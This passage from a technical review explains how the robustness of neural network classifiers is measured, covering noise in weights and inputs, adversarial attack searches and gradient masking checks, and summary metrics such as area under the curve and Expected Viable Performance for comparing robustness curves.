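| 20, 20, 20 | 93.8% |
| 30, 30, 30 | 95.3% |
| 350, 250, 200 | 97.5% |

Networks with more units withstood noise better. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since each unit in a wide network adds up many independent errors that partly cancel. The weights support this explanation. After each hidden layer, the widest network multiplied the noise variance by between 5.1 and 8.9, compared with 13.3 to 23.8 for the network with 20 units per layer. But the wide network was also more accurate without noise, and if its margins were larger, that alone could let it absorb more noise.

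The last variable is whether noise enters before or after the activation function. In the network with a single hidden layer, additive noise on the outputs had little effect on accuracy up to a strength of about 0.14, but at 1.4 it reduced accuracy to 31.6%. Multiplicative noise of the same strength reduced it to 47.8%. The same amount of noise did much less harm when applied before the sigmoid, where multiplicative noise was more damaging than additive noise.

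Much of the noise filtering that Maksimov and colleagues attribute to the sigmoid follows from scale. Sigmoid outputs never exceed 1, so multiplicative noise on them is always smaller than additive noise with the same $\sigma$. Weighted sums have no such limit. When a sum is 5, multiplicative noise causes an error five times as large as additive noise with the same $\sigma$, while additive noise of a given strength may be small compared with the sums. Noise budgets before and after the activation function are therefore in different units.

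### Training for noisy weights

Jacobson and colleagues asked how to train a network for weight noise of a known strength. The obvious answer is to use the same strength in training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection with a hundred classes, and drew new weight noise for every batch of images. Each result below is the average test accuracy over three trained networks and ten samples of noise:

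| Noise in training | No noise at test | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.03 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.03 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.07 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 75.2% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

If we interpolate linearly between the measured points, the network trained without noise loses five points of accuracy at a noise strength of about 0.026. The network trained with noise of strength 0.08 loses five points at about 0.045, starting from a clean accuracy two points lower. Neither network's accuracy falls halfway to chance within the range tested, so the table has no midpoint noise level for them.

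The best training noise was stronger than the test noise in every noisy column. At a test noise of 0.02, the gain over matched training was a negligible 0.01 points, but at 0.07 it was two points. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the benefit to generalisation. On another dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, matched noise usually gave the best accuracy on the training images, while the strongest training noise gave the worst accuracy on those images and the best on new ones. These results seem to conflict with Klein's finding that matched noise works best, but he added noise of a fixed absolute strength to activations, and the rule may differ for weights.

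Sharpness-aware minimisation replaces random noise in training with something close to a worst case. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and computes the update from there. This beat random noise when the test noise was weak (79.1% against 77.7% at 0.02) but did worse when it was strong (66.5% against 71.0% at 0.05). Large perturbations push the network early in training into regions where the loss is so flat that training stalls. Starting the perturbation at zero and increasing it during training helped both methods, and raised the best result for random noise at 0.07 from 61.4% to 65.3%.

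Ordinary training can reduce a network's noise budget, and measuring only clean accuracy would miss this. Jacobson and colleagues trained a network without noise and tested it throughout training with a weight noise of 0.05. Its clean accuracy kept rising until training converged, but its accuracy under noise peaked earlier and then declined.

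## How is the breaking point measured for perturbed inputs?

An image's breaking point is the size of the smallest change that causes an error. Finding that change requires searching a space with thousands of dimensions, so the measured value depends on how good the search is. For random changes, experimenters can estimate accuracy from a sample without such a search.

### Noise, corruptions and attacks

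Random noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value. If those numbers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the image has $d$ values, the change has an $\ell_2$ length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$.

Natural corruptions imitate changes that happen to real photographs, such as blur, fog or a slight rotation. Norms are a poor measure of their severity, because moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes most of its values and can give a large $\ell_2$ distance, though a person would hardly notice. Curves for corruptions therefore need their own severity scale, such as degrees of rotation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends testing on natural corruptions for any defence that claims general robustness, as long as the network didn't train on the same corruptions.

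For adversarial perturbations, the evaluator has to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and which changes are allowed. In a worst-case test, the attacker normally knows everything about the network, including its weights, and may make any change up to a given size in a given norm.

Random testing is a poor substitute for a search. According to the guidelines, if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

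### From breaking points to a curve

Suppose an attack on ten test images finds these $\ell_2$ breaking points, sorted from smallest to largest:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking point | 0 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 1.17 |

The network misclassifies the first image even when it is unperturbed, so the robustness curve starts at 90% and drops by ten percentage points at each later breaking point. At a perturbation size of 0.30, six images have larger breaking points, so accuracy is 60%. If failure means falling below half the clean accuracy, the budget is 0.40, because the network classifies only four images correctly at that size. The mean of the ten breaking points, 0.42, equals the area under the curve up to the size where accuracy reaches zero.

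One search per image therefore gives the whole curve if the search returns a distance. Some attacks only test whether the classifier fails at a perturbation size chosen beforehand. The experimenter then has to repeat the attack at each size or find each image's breaking point by binary search.

### Two ways to search

A fixed-size attack looks for the most harmful change within a chosen size $\varepsilon$:

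1. Start from the image plus a small random change.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move the image a short step in a direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds $\varepsilon$, or a pixel has left its valid range, move to the nearest permitted image.
5. Repeat, often for hundreds of steps, and check whether the prediction is wrong.

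A minimum-norm attack uses similar steps but adjusts the permitted size as it goes. Scionis and colleagues converted a strong fixed-size attack, APGD, into one of this kind:

1. Estimate the distance to the nearest wrong answer from the loss and its gradient, and use this as the first radius.
2. Take a gradient step within that radius.
3. If the network now misclassifies the image, save the change if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the radius. Otherwise, enlarge the radius.
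4. After a set number of steps, return the smallest change that worked.

### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to an image's breaking point, because a smaller change might also work. A curve drawn from attacks therefore lies on or above the true one. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, just as a poor ranking of units makes it look more tolerant of targeted ablation.

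Taking the smallest distance that any attack finds for each image tightens the bound. If one attack finds distances of 0.5 and 0.2 for two images and another finds 0.3 and 0.4, the combined distances are 0.3 and 0.2.

Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. The simplest proof uses a limit on how fast the margin can change. If the margin of the cat image is 1.5 and can fall by at most 10 per unit of change in the input, no change shorter than 0.15 can produce an error. If an attack succeeds at 0.40, the true breaking point is between 0.15 and 0.40. A tight limit is hard to find. Multiplying the greatest amplification in each layer gives a valid limit, but it is usually very loose, for the same reason as the bound for crashed neurons.

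In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommended proofs over attacks where proofs were available, but most proof methods worked only on networks designed for them. Verifying an arbitrary network, even one of modest size, was often computationally intractable. The best defences without proofs often had an estimated robustness orders of magnitude higher than that of certified defences. The true gap may have been smaller, because those estimates came from attacks, which give only upper bounds on robustness. A certificate also covers only the images it was computed for, not new ones.

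### Gradient masking

Some defences make a network's errors harder for an attack to find without increasing the size of the change needed to cause one. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. A very small change to the image usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. A somewhat larger change could still cross a rounding threshold and cause an error. This effect, called gradient masking, raises the measured curve but not the true one.

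The guidelines recommend several checks that can expose it:

- **Increase the size until accuracy reaches zero.** With no limit on size, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so an attack that still fails is faulty. Some results are impossible at much smaller sizes too. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.5 can turn any image into plain grey, so no classifier can beat random guessing there.
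- **Compare sizes.** A larger permitted change includes every smaller one, so the success rate should never fall as the size grows.
- **Compare attacks.** Many small steps should work better than one large step. Attacks that use gradients should work better than attacks that see only the network's outputs, and if they don't, masking is the likely reason.
- **Borrow adversarial examples.** Images that fool a similar undefended network often fool the defended one, and the attacker doesn't need the defended network's gradients to make them.
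- **Try brute force.** A few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images should not find errors that the attack missed.
- **Double the number of steps.** If this finds more errors, the search had not finished.

In a network with internal noise, gradients differ from run to run, so the attacker can average them over several runs at each step. The evaluator should also fix the noise at a single draw and check that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty.

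According to the guidelines, passing every check doesn't prove that a defence works, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass them all. If a later attack lowers a network's accuracy from 99% to 80%, the correct figure for the earlier experiment is 80%.

### Attack ensembles in 2026

The usual benchmark for robust classifiers uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks at a single perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues instead ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest distance any of them found for each image. Running the full pool takes a lot of computation, so they used 17 defended networks to work out which attacks improved the results most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass. They then built ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image and tested them on 13 other networks.

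At AutoAttack's reference perturbation sizes, the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 networks for $\ell_2$, on 10 for $\ell_1$ and on 5 for $\ell_\infty$. On average, the accuracy measured with the ensemble was 1.5 points lower for $\ell_2$ and 0.6 points lower for $\ell_1$, but 0.2 points higher for $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_2$ difference was largest for one ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy at a size of 3.0 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Nearly a quarter of the accuracy measured with AutoAttack was therefore due to its weaker search, though the ensemble used over five times as many queries on that network.

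More queries can only lower a measured curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000. Under their attacks, the new network's curve would still be lower after 12,000 queries. But the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new network's.

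Their pool contains only attacks that use gradients and have access to the network's weights. It can therefore show that one gradient attack is weaker than another, but it can't fairly test a defence that masks its gradients.

### Concentrated and spread-out changes

An $\ell_1$ limit of 4 lets an attacker change four pixel values from 0 to 1, or 400 of them by 0.01. Attacks under this norm tend to make a few large changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether the attacks need such large changes. They kept the $\ell_1$ limit, added a cap on the change to any single value, and recorded how often three attacks still succeeded as they lowered the cap.

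Attacks on networks with ordinary training hardly needed large changes to individual values. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attacks kept at least 95% of their original success rate under a cap of 32/255 or lower. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an $\ell_1$ limit of 20, APGD's success rate fell only from 89.0% to 85.0% under a cap of 4/255. An attacker who uses the whole limit under that cap has to change at least 1,275 of the image's 150,528 values.

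Networks trained to resist attacks varied more. For two networks trained against small $\ell_\infty$ changes, APGD lost over 5% of its success under every cap tested. This fits the idea that training against faint changes leaves a network exposed to drastic ones. A second attack, SLIDE, lost no more than 5% of its success with a cap of 64/255 on one of these networks and 4/255 on the other. But SLIDE fooled the ImageNet network on only 6% of images, while APGD fooled it on 21%, so SLIDE's results are weaker evidence about what the network can withstand.

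Two of the experiments also show how much a poor search can distort a curve. Shirian and colleagues compared enforcing the cap during the search with running an ordinary attack and trimming the large changes afterwards. On a CIFAR-10 network, one attack succeeded on 91.9% of images with the cap enforced during the search, but on only 3.8% with trimming. An experimenter who used only trimming would have judged a fragile network very robust.

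The other case is a vision transformer on ImageNet, where APGD succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so removing the cap can't lower the true success rate. At least 15 points of the network's apparent robustness without the cap must therefore have come from the search missing changes that would have worked.

### Why random noise is so much weaker

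A linear classifier shows how the size of an image affects the gap between random and adversarial changes. Let $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$ be the margin over the nearest rival class. A change $\delta$ alters it by $w\cdot\delta$, and the shortest way to bring it to zero is to move directly against $w$. The breaking distance is

$$r^\star=\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|}$$

Now move along a random line that makes an angle $\theta$ with $w$. Only the part of the movement along $w$ affects the margin, so the line reaches the boundary at a distance of

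$$t=\frac{r^\star}{|\cos\theta|}$$

The squared cosines of the angles between $w$ and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so its squared cosine averages $1/d$. The typical cosine is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and

$$t\approx\sqrt{d}\;r^\star$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so random noise must be about 55 times as long as the best attack. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the factor is about 390. In half of all random noise samples, the error has the wrong sign and increases the margin.

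The same calculation gives the whole noise curve of a two-class linear classifier. Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ per pixel changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, so it causes an error with probability $\Phi(-r^\star/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With a breaking distance of 0.2, noise of strength 0.1 causes an error 2.3% of the time, even though the noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5. Under this formula, a network with larger breaking distances also has a larger noise budget, which is consistent with the guidelines' observation that adversarially robust networks tend to resist random noise better.

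Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the square-root gap for linear classifiers and gave an example of a classifier with perfect accuracy but a tiny breaking distance. Each image contains one line, either vertical or horizontal. Images with a vertical line are brighter by a small amount $a$ at every pixel, and those with a horizontal line are darker by $a$. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the brightness, without using the direction of the line. If the images have 100 by 100 pixels and $a$ is 0.0001, an attacker needs to change each pixel by only 0.0001, which is a perturbation of length 0.01. Random noise would typically need a length of about 1 to change the classification.

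### Curved boundaries and random subspaces

Neural networks are not linear, and a curved boundary might come much closer to an input in some directions than a flat one. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the law to boundaries that curve only slightly. It also covered cases between random and worst-case damage, in which the attacker chooses the worst change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions.

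For a linear classifier, the attacker's best choice is the part of $w$ that lies in the subspace. Its length is about $\sqrt{m/d}$ times that of $w$, so the shortest successful change has length

$$\|r_S\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r^\star$$

Setting $m = 1$ gives the random case, and $m = d$ gives the full attack. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the full attack needs, which may still be too faint to see.

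The extension to curved boundaries defines curvature as $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most curved point. The theorem requires $R$ to be at least about $5d/m$ times the breaking distance when $m$ is large, and more when $m$ is small. The radius must therefore be about 500 times the breaking distance for an attacker with 1% of the dimensions, and over 750,000 times for purely random noise on an ImageNet picture. This requirement applies to the boundary between the image's class and each nearby rival, so sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it. The theorem also assumes smooth boundaries, but a network of rectified units has boundaries made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

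The law nevertheless worked well in practice. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested it on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions. On average, the measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. The tests didn't include purely random noise, where the curvature condition is hardest to meet, and both distances came from attacks, which give only upper bounds. They also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of three words, and found a combination of these copies that changed a network's answer to "pineapple" without visibly changing the picture.

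### Noise tests that miss nearby errors

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, tested how often random noise reveals an error that an attack has already found nearby. For each vulnerable image, they recorded the length of the smallest successful attack, then drew 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. An image counted as failing if any of the 2,000 changes caused an error. The first three rows are medians over networks that each distinguish two classes:

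| Test images | Vulnerable to attack | Fail under noise, 2× | Fail under noise, 5× | Fail under noise, 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Testing the ImageNet networks with noise ten times as large as the attacks would reveal errors on only about one in fifty vulnerable images, even with 2,000 tries per image. Sutton and colleagues proved that, for a point near a flat boundary, the chance of a random change causing an error becomes exponentially small as the dimension grows. On CIFAR-10, adding noise in training greatly reduced accuracy and did not significantly reduce vulnerability to attack.

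Noise still caused errors more often than it would if the boundary were flat. Under the linear formula, a random change ten times as long as the best attack on a CIFAR-10 image should cause an error about once in 65 million draws, so an error should almost never occur in 2,000 draws. At least one occurred for 40.6% of the vulnerable images. The boundaries may curve towards the images in some directions, or the attacks may have missed smaller changes that cause errors. If the true breaking distances were about 60% of the measured ones, a flat boundary would produce roughly one error in 2,000 draws.

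### A noise curve for a black box

Random noise is still a reasonable test for networks that will face noise rather than attackers. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) proposed a method that needs only the network's outputs. They add Gaussian noise to the test data, scaled to each input feature's standard deviation, and compute the average error. They repeat this many times, take the 95th percentile of these averages, and divide it by the error without noise. Plotting this ratio against the noise strength $\sigma$ gives a curve that starts near 1 and rises.

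For classifiers, the error is a Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer and ranges from 0 to 1. It can therefore change when the classifier loses confidence, even before any prediction changes. The 95% level is only a statistical upper bound for random noise of that strength, and an attacker could cause much larger errors.

Levene and Harris then fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that rises faster at the start than it levels off at the end:

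$$f(\sigma)=l+(u-l)\,\exp\!\big(-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}\big)$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits, $b$ sets the steepness, and $c$ is the noise strength at which the curve rises fastest. The curve isn't symmetrical, unlike the logistic curve used for midpoint noise levels. A natural budget is the noise strength at which the error doubles. For an MNIST classifier with 97.9% accuracy, that was 0.15 when every pixel was noisy and 0.46 when each pixel had a one-in-four chance of being noisy. Doubling is a strict threshold for a network this accurate, because its Brier score rises only from 0.014 to 0.027.

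The fits have $R^2$ above 0.99 for every dataset, but they can still be inaccurate at low noise, where strict budgets lie. For MNIST with noise in every pixel, the published parameters give a curve that starts at 0.63, although the ratio without noise is 1 by definition. The curve rises to about 31, so an error of 0.37 at the start barely affects $R^2$.

Levene and Harris also ranked five networks, each trained on a different dataset, after rescaling all the fitted curves to the same height. A network that predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year came first, and the MNIST classifier came last. But the cancer network's error doubles at a noise strength of only 0.055, the lowest of the five, and its fitted curve levels off at 242 times the original error. Rescaling removes differences in how much the error grows, so a network's rank depends mostly on how late its curve rises.

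## How should two curves be compared?

The comparison is simplest when two classifiers suffer the same kind of damage, so that their curves share a horizontal axis. If one curve is higher everywhere, that classifier has the larger budget for any required accuracy. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold. In this invented example, an experimenter silences the units of two ten-class classifiers in random order:

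| Units silenced | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier A | 95% | 93% | 75% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Classifier B | 85% | 82% | 76% | 62% | 35% | 10% |

With straight lines between the points, the curves cross when about 38% of units are silent. If an application needs 80% accuracy, A can lose 34.4% of its units and B only 26.7%. If 50% accuracy is enough, A can lose 52.5% and B 68.9%.

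### Crossings in published results

Many papers report results for too few perturbation sizes to show whether two curves cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single perturbation size, five for a few sizes, and five for the whole range. Three of the five papers that covered the whole range studied a defence that yields a certified distance for each image anyway.

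Risse and colleagues then attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published. They used $\ell_\infty$ changes of three sizes, all within the usual range for this dataset. Their error rates correspond to these accuracies:

| Training method | Size 1/255 | Size 4/255 | Size 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Training on attacked images (adversarial training) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
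| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Enlarged margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Enlarged margins for two norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network was the best at 1/255 and the worst of the four defended networks at 8/255, though by only one point.

Testing at a few more sizes doesn't guarantee that a crossing will show up. Risse and colleagues proved that, for any two finite lists of sizes with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every size on the first list and the other at every size on the second. Their construction uses points on a line, with one classifier's boundary close to one class and the other's close to the other class. Moving a point then changes where one curve drops without affecting the other curve nearby, so the curves can be made to cross anywhere. The theorem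 shows that such crossings are possible with contrived data, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

Training can also target a particular threshold. Two of the networks that Risse and colleagues examined, one for digits and one for clothing, were trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ input perturbations of up to 0.1. Both robustness curves change slope at about that size, and the researchers suggest that the networks may have overfitted to the threshold.

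Göpfert and colleagues, who first proposed robustness curves, considered the choice of norm as well as the threshold. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the horizontal axis, by an amount that depends on the weights. The curves of two linear classifiers may therefore cross in $\ell_2$ but not in $\ell_\infty$. With a curved decision boundary, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. In one example, they placed points at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 from a parabola. The $\ell_2$ curve has a single jump, while the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ curves have several steps.

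Crossings remain common among stronger defences. Scionis and colleagues compared 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. Changing the perturbation size from the benchmark's reference value moved 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks at least five places in the ranking under $\ell_2$, and all ten ImageNet networks at least two places under $\ell_\infty$. They saw only one pair of $\ell_\infty$ curves cross above the reference size, so most of the ImageNet changes presumably occur at smaller sizes, where differences in clean accuracy still matter a lot.

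### What each summary number hides

A results table has little room for whole curves, so researchers usually reduce each curve to one number. These are the main options for classifiers A and B:

| Summary | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget for 80% accuracy | 34.4% | 26.7% |
| Budget for 50% accuracy | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Budget for a loss of five points | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Midpoint between clean accuracy and chance | 51.3% | 70.7% |
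| Area under the curve | 54.1% | 60.5% |
| Expected Viable Performance, usable accuracy 80% | 31.3% | 22.1% |
| Expected Viable Performance, usable accuracy 25% | 49.6% | 58.4% |

A budget for a fixed accuracy is useful if the application requires a minimum accuracy. This budget depends heavily on clean accuracy. For example, A can lose 15 points before reaching the 80% threshold, but B can lose only 5. A network that starts below the threshold has a budget of zero, however slowly its accuracy declines.

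Defining the budget by a fixed loss of accuracy removes A's advantage of starting with higher accuracy, and B then has the larger budget. But a five-point loss doubles A's error rate, from 5% to 10%, while raising B's by only a third, from 15% to 20%. A network that guesses at random can't lose five points under random damage, so it never fails by this measure.

The midpoint adjusts for both clean accuracy and chance, but it doesn't show how well a network performs under mild damage. At its midpoint, B classifies only 47.5% of images correctly, which may be too few for any use. The accuracy at the midpoint also depends on the number of classes. For a network with 90% clean accuracy, it is 70% with two classes, 50% with ten and 45% with a thousand.

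The area covers the whole curve, including the part where neither network is usable. B has the larger area only because of its lead beyond 38% of units. Chance inflates the area too: a network that guesses has an area of 50% with two classes and 0.1% with a thousand. With $K$ classes, we can remove both clean accuracy and chance by rescaling:

$$\tilde A(d)=\frac{A(d)-1/K}{A(0)-1/K}$$

The rescaled areas are 0.52 for A and 0.67 for B. They don't show that A is ten points more accurate when intact, so readers still need the clean accuracy.

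Göpfert and colleagues remove the effect of clean accuracy in another way, with margin curves that count the images whose predicted class can change, whether or not the original prediction was right. The equivalent for ablation is the share of predictions that still match the intact network's.

Scionis and colleagues turn the area into a relative score, the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest breaking distance of any defence in their pool. These distances define an ideal defence, and the index is a defence's area divided by the ideal defence's area. Suppose defence X has breaking distances of 0.2 and 0.6 on two images, and defence Y has 0.5 and 0.3. The ideal distances are 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.55. X and Y both average 0.40, so both score 0.73. But at a perturbation size of 0.25, Y gets both images right and X gets only one, while at 0.55, X gets one right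 and Y gets neither. The index ranks defences in the same order as the area and, like the area, doesn't show where their curves cross. Adding a stronger defence to the pool can also lower every existing score, although it doesn't change their order.

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, proposed counting only the part of the curve where accuracy is high enough to be useful. In one of their examples, a program reads handwriting to sort mail, and an error rate above 5% costs more than the program saves. Differences between two programs that both exceed this error rate don't matter, because nobody would use either. Expected Viable Performance (EVP) is the area up to the budget for the minimum usable accuracy $\tau$:

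$$\text{EVP}(\tau)=\int_0^{B(\tau)}A(d)\,\mathrm{d}d$$

This equals the budget multiplied by the average accuracy up to that point. For A with a usable accuracy of 80%, it is 0.344 × 90.8%, or 31.3%.

The choice of threshold $\tau$ can decide which network ranks first. McCoppin and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_2$ attacks. The network with ordinary training had the highest EVP when $\tau$ was above about 95%. Between 85% and 95%, a network trained against small perturbations did best, and as $\tau$ fell further, the best networks were those trained against successively larger perturbations. Plotting EVP against $\tau$, as they did, shows these changes in ranking.

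When the application doesn't suggest a threshold, they propose a default based on a standard measure of effect size:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)}$$

This gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. Few people would call a classifier usable if it was wrong 98% of the time, and McCoppin and colleagues used 50% in their ImageNet illustrations. EVP is also very sensitive near the threshold. If $\tau$ is 80%, a network that levels off at 81% gets credit for the whole plateau, while one that levels off at 79% gets none. McCoppin and colleagues leave softer thresholds to future work.

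### What to plot besides accuracy

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A network that calls everything a cat and a network that spreads its answers at random both score 10% on ten equally common classes. Galloway and colleagues therefore also plotted the mutual information between the prediction $T$ and the true label $Y$:

$$I(T;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid T)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the prediction, and $H(Y\mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward.

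They tested two networks on 1,000 images from SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, for which $H(Y)$ is about 3.2 bits. Their horizontal axis is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, $20\log_{10}(1+\|x\|/\|\delta\|)$, so smaller values mean more damage. A change with one-ninth the norm of the image gives 20 decibels, and a change with the same norm as the image gives about 6.

One attack tried to make the networks read every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. As the changes grew, accuracy fell to zero, but the mutual information fell by only about 0.50 bits in one network and 0.75 in the other, and then rose to its maximum. A network that always follows this pattern is always wrong, but its answer still identifies the label. Another attack aimed at every wrong digit in turn. The information fell to zero and then recovered to about 0.2 bits, because by then the prediction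 was never the true digit. Ruling out one of ten equally common labels provides $\log_2(10/9)$, or about 0.15 bits.

The attacker knows each label and chooses the change accordingly, so the attack puts information about the label into the image. The curve would therefore rise to the maximum even if the altered images looked like noise to a person, so the rise alone can't establish Galloway and colleagues' interpretation that the images have become genuine examples of the target digits. Silenced units and random noise contain no information about the label, so any label information that remains after those kinds of damage must come from the original image. Small samples also inflate the estimate of this information. With 1,000 images and ten classes, a network that guesses at random would appear to convey about 0.06 bits.

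Confidence is also worth plotting. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, point out that accuracy counts a correct answer given with 51% probability the same as one given with 99%. They prefer the cross-entropy loss, which can rise before any prediction changes. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

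In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) add two entropies. Prediction entropy measures how evenly a network's answers are spread over the classes, so it is zero if the network labels every image a cat. Outcome entropy measures how uncertain the network is about each image. In their pruned networks, outcome entropy was still below its maximum after accuracy had reached its lowest level. They take this as a hint that some information still passes from input to output. However, a completely disconnected network could give the same result if its biases favoured some classes over others.

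### Gradual and abrupt failure

Galloway and colleagues associate gradual curves with robustness. They compared two networks, and the one with the more gradual curve had been trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. They also started from noise and altered it until each network classified it as a particular digit with full confidence. The resulting images contained recognisable digits for the network trained with weight decay, but were still mostly noise for the other. The network trained with weight decay had lower clean accuracy, at 90% against 94%. Two networks are too few to establish a general link between gradual curves and robustness.

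Pesce and colleagues make a stronger claim about abrupt failure. They argue that pruning causes a phase transition, like the loss of magnetism in a magnet heated to a critical temperature. They removed the smallest weights from a fully connected network and a convolutional network in 5,000 steps, training on MNIST digits or a similar set of Japanese characters. Accuracy stayed nearly level for most of the process. The fully connected network collapsed when fewer than 1% of its connections were left on the digits, and at about 1.2% on the Japanese characters. Near the collapse, they fitted

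$$A\propto(p-p_c)^{\mu}$$

where $p$ is the share of connections left, $p_c$ is its critical value and $\mu$ describes the shape of the fall.

Their evidence doesn't settle whether this is a phase transition. A true transition should become sharper as the system grows, but they tested only one size of each design. Because the exponents are roughly consistent, they suggest that all the networks share the same kind of transition, but the results for the fully connected network on Japanese characters fluctuated too much for a reliable estimate. They also retrained the networks after every step, so their curves are not ablation curves. They report that without retraining, performance degrades rapidly and the critical behaviour is obscured.

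Pan and colleagues studied something closer to an ablation curve. They trained fully connected networks on 10,000 to 60,000 digits, then silenced neurons at random without retraining. In networks trained with 10% dropout, more training data lowered the loss until about 60% of the neurons were silenced, and raised it beyond that point. They interpret this crossing of the loss curves as a phase transition, though accuracy fell too gradually for them to locate it. A simpler explanation may be that more data makes a network more confident, so its mistakes under heavy damage raise the loss by more. The amount of training data also varied only sixfold, a narrow range for testing a scaling law.

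The most literal kind of abrupt failure would be a break in every path from input to output. In a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers of $W$ neurons, a path exists as long as every layer has at least one working neuron. If each neuron is silent with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$(1-p^W)^L$$

*Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (Devlin and Sanders, 2025) analyses this for very deep networks. The paths break at a sharp critical value of $p$ if width grows in proportion to the logarithm of depth. If width grows faster, a path almost certainly remains, and if it grows more slowly, almost certainly none does. With ten layers of 100 neurons, the expected number of layers with no active neurons reaches one only when about 97.7% of neurons are silent. An ordinary classifier will usually fail long before that, so disconnection is unlikely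 to explain its curve. Devlin and Sanders say it is unknown whether practical networks enter the range they studied.

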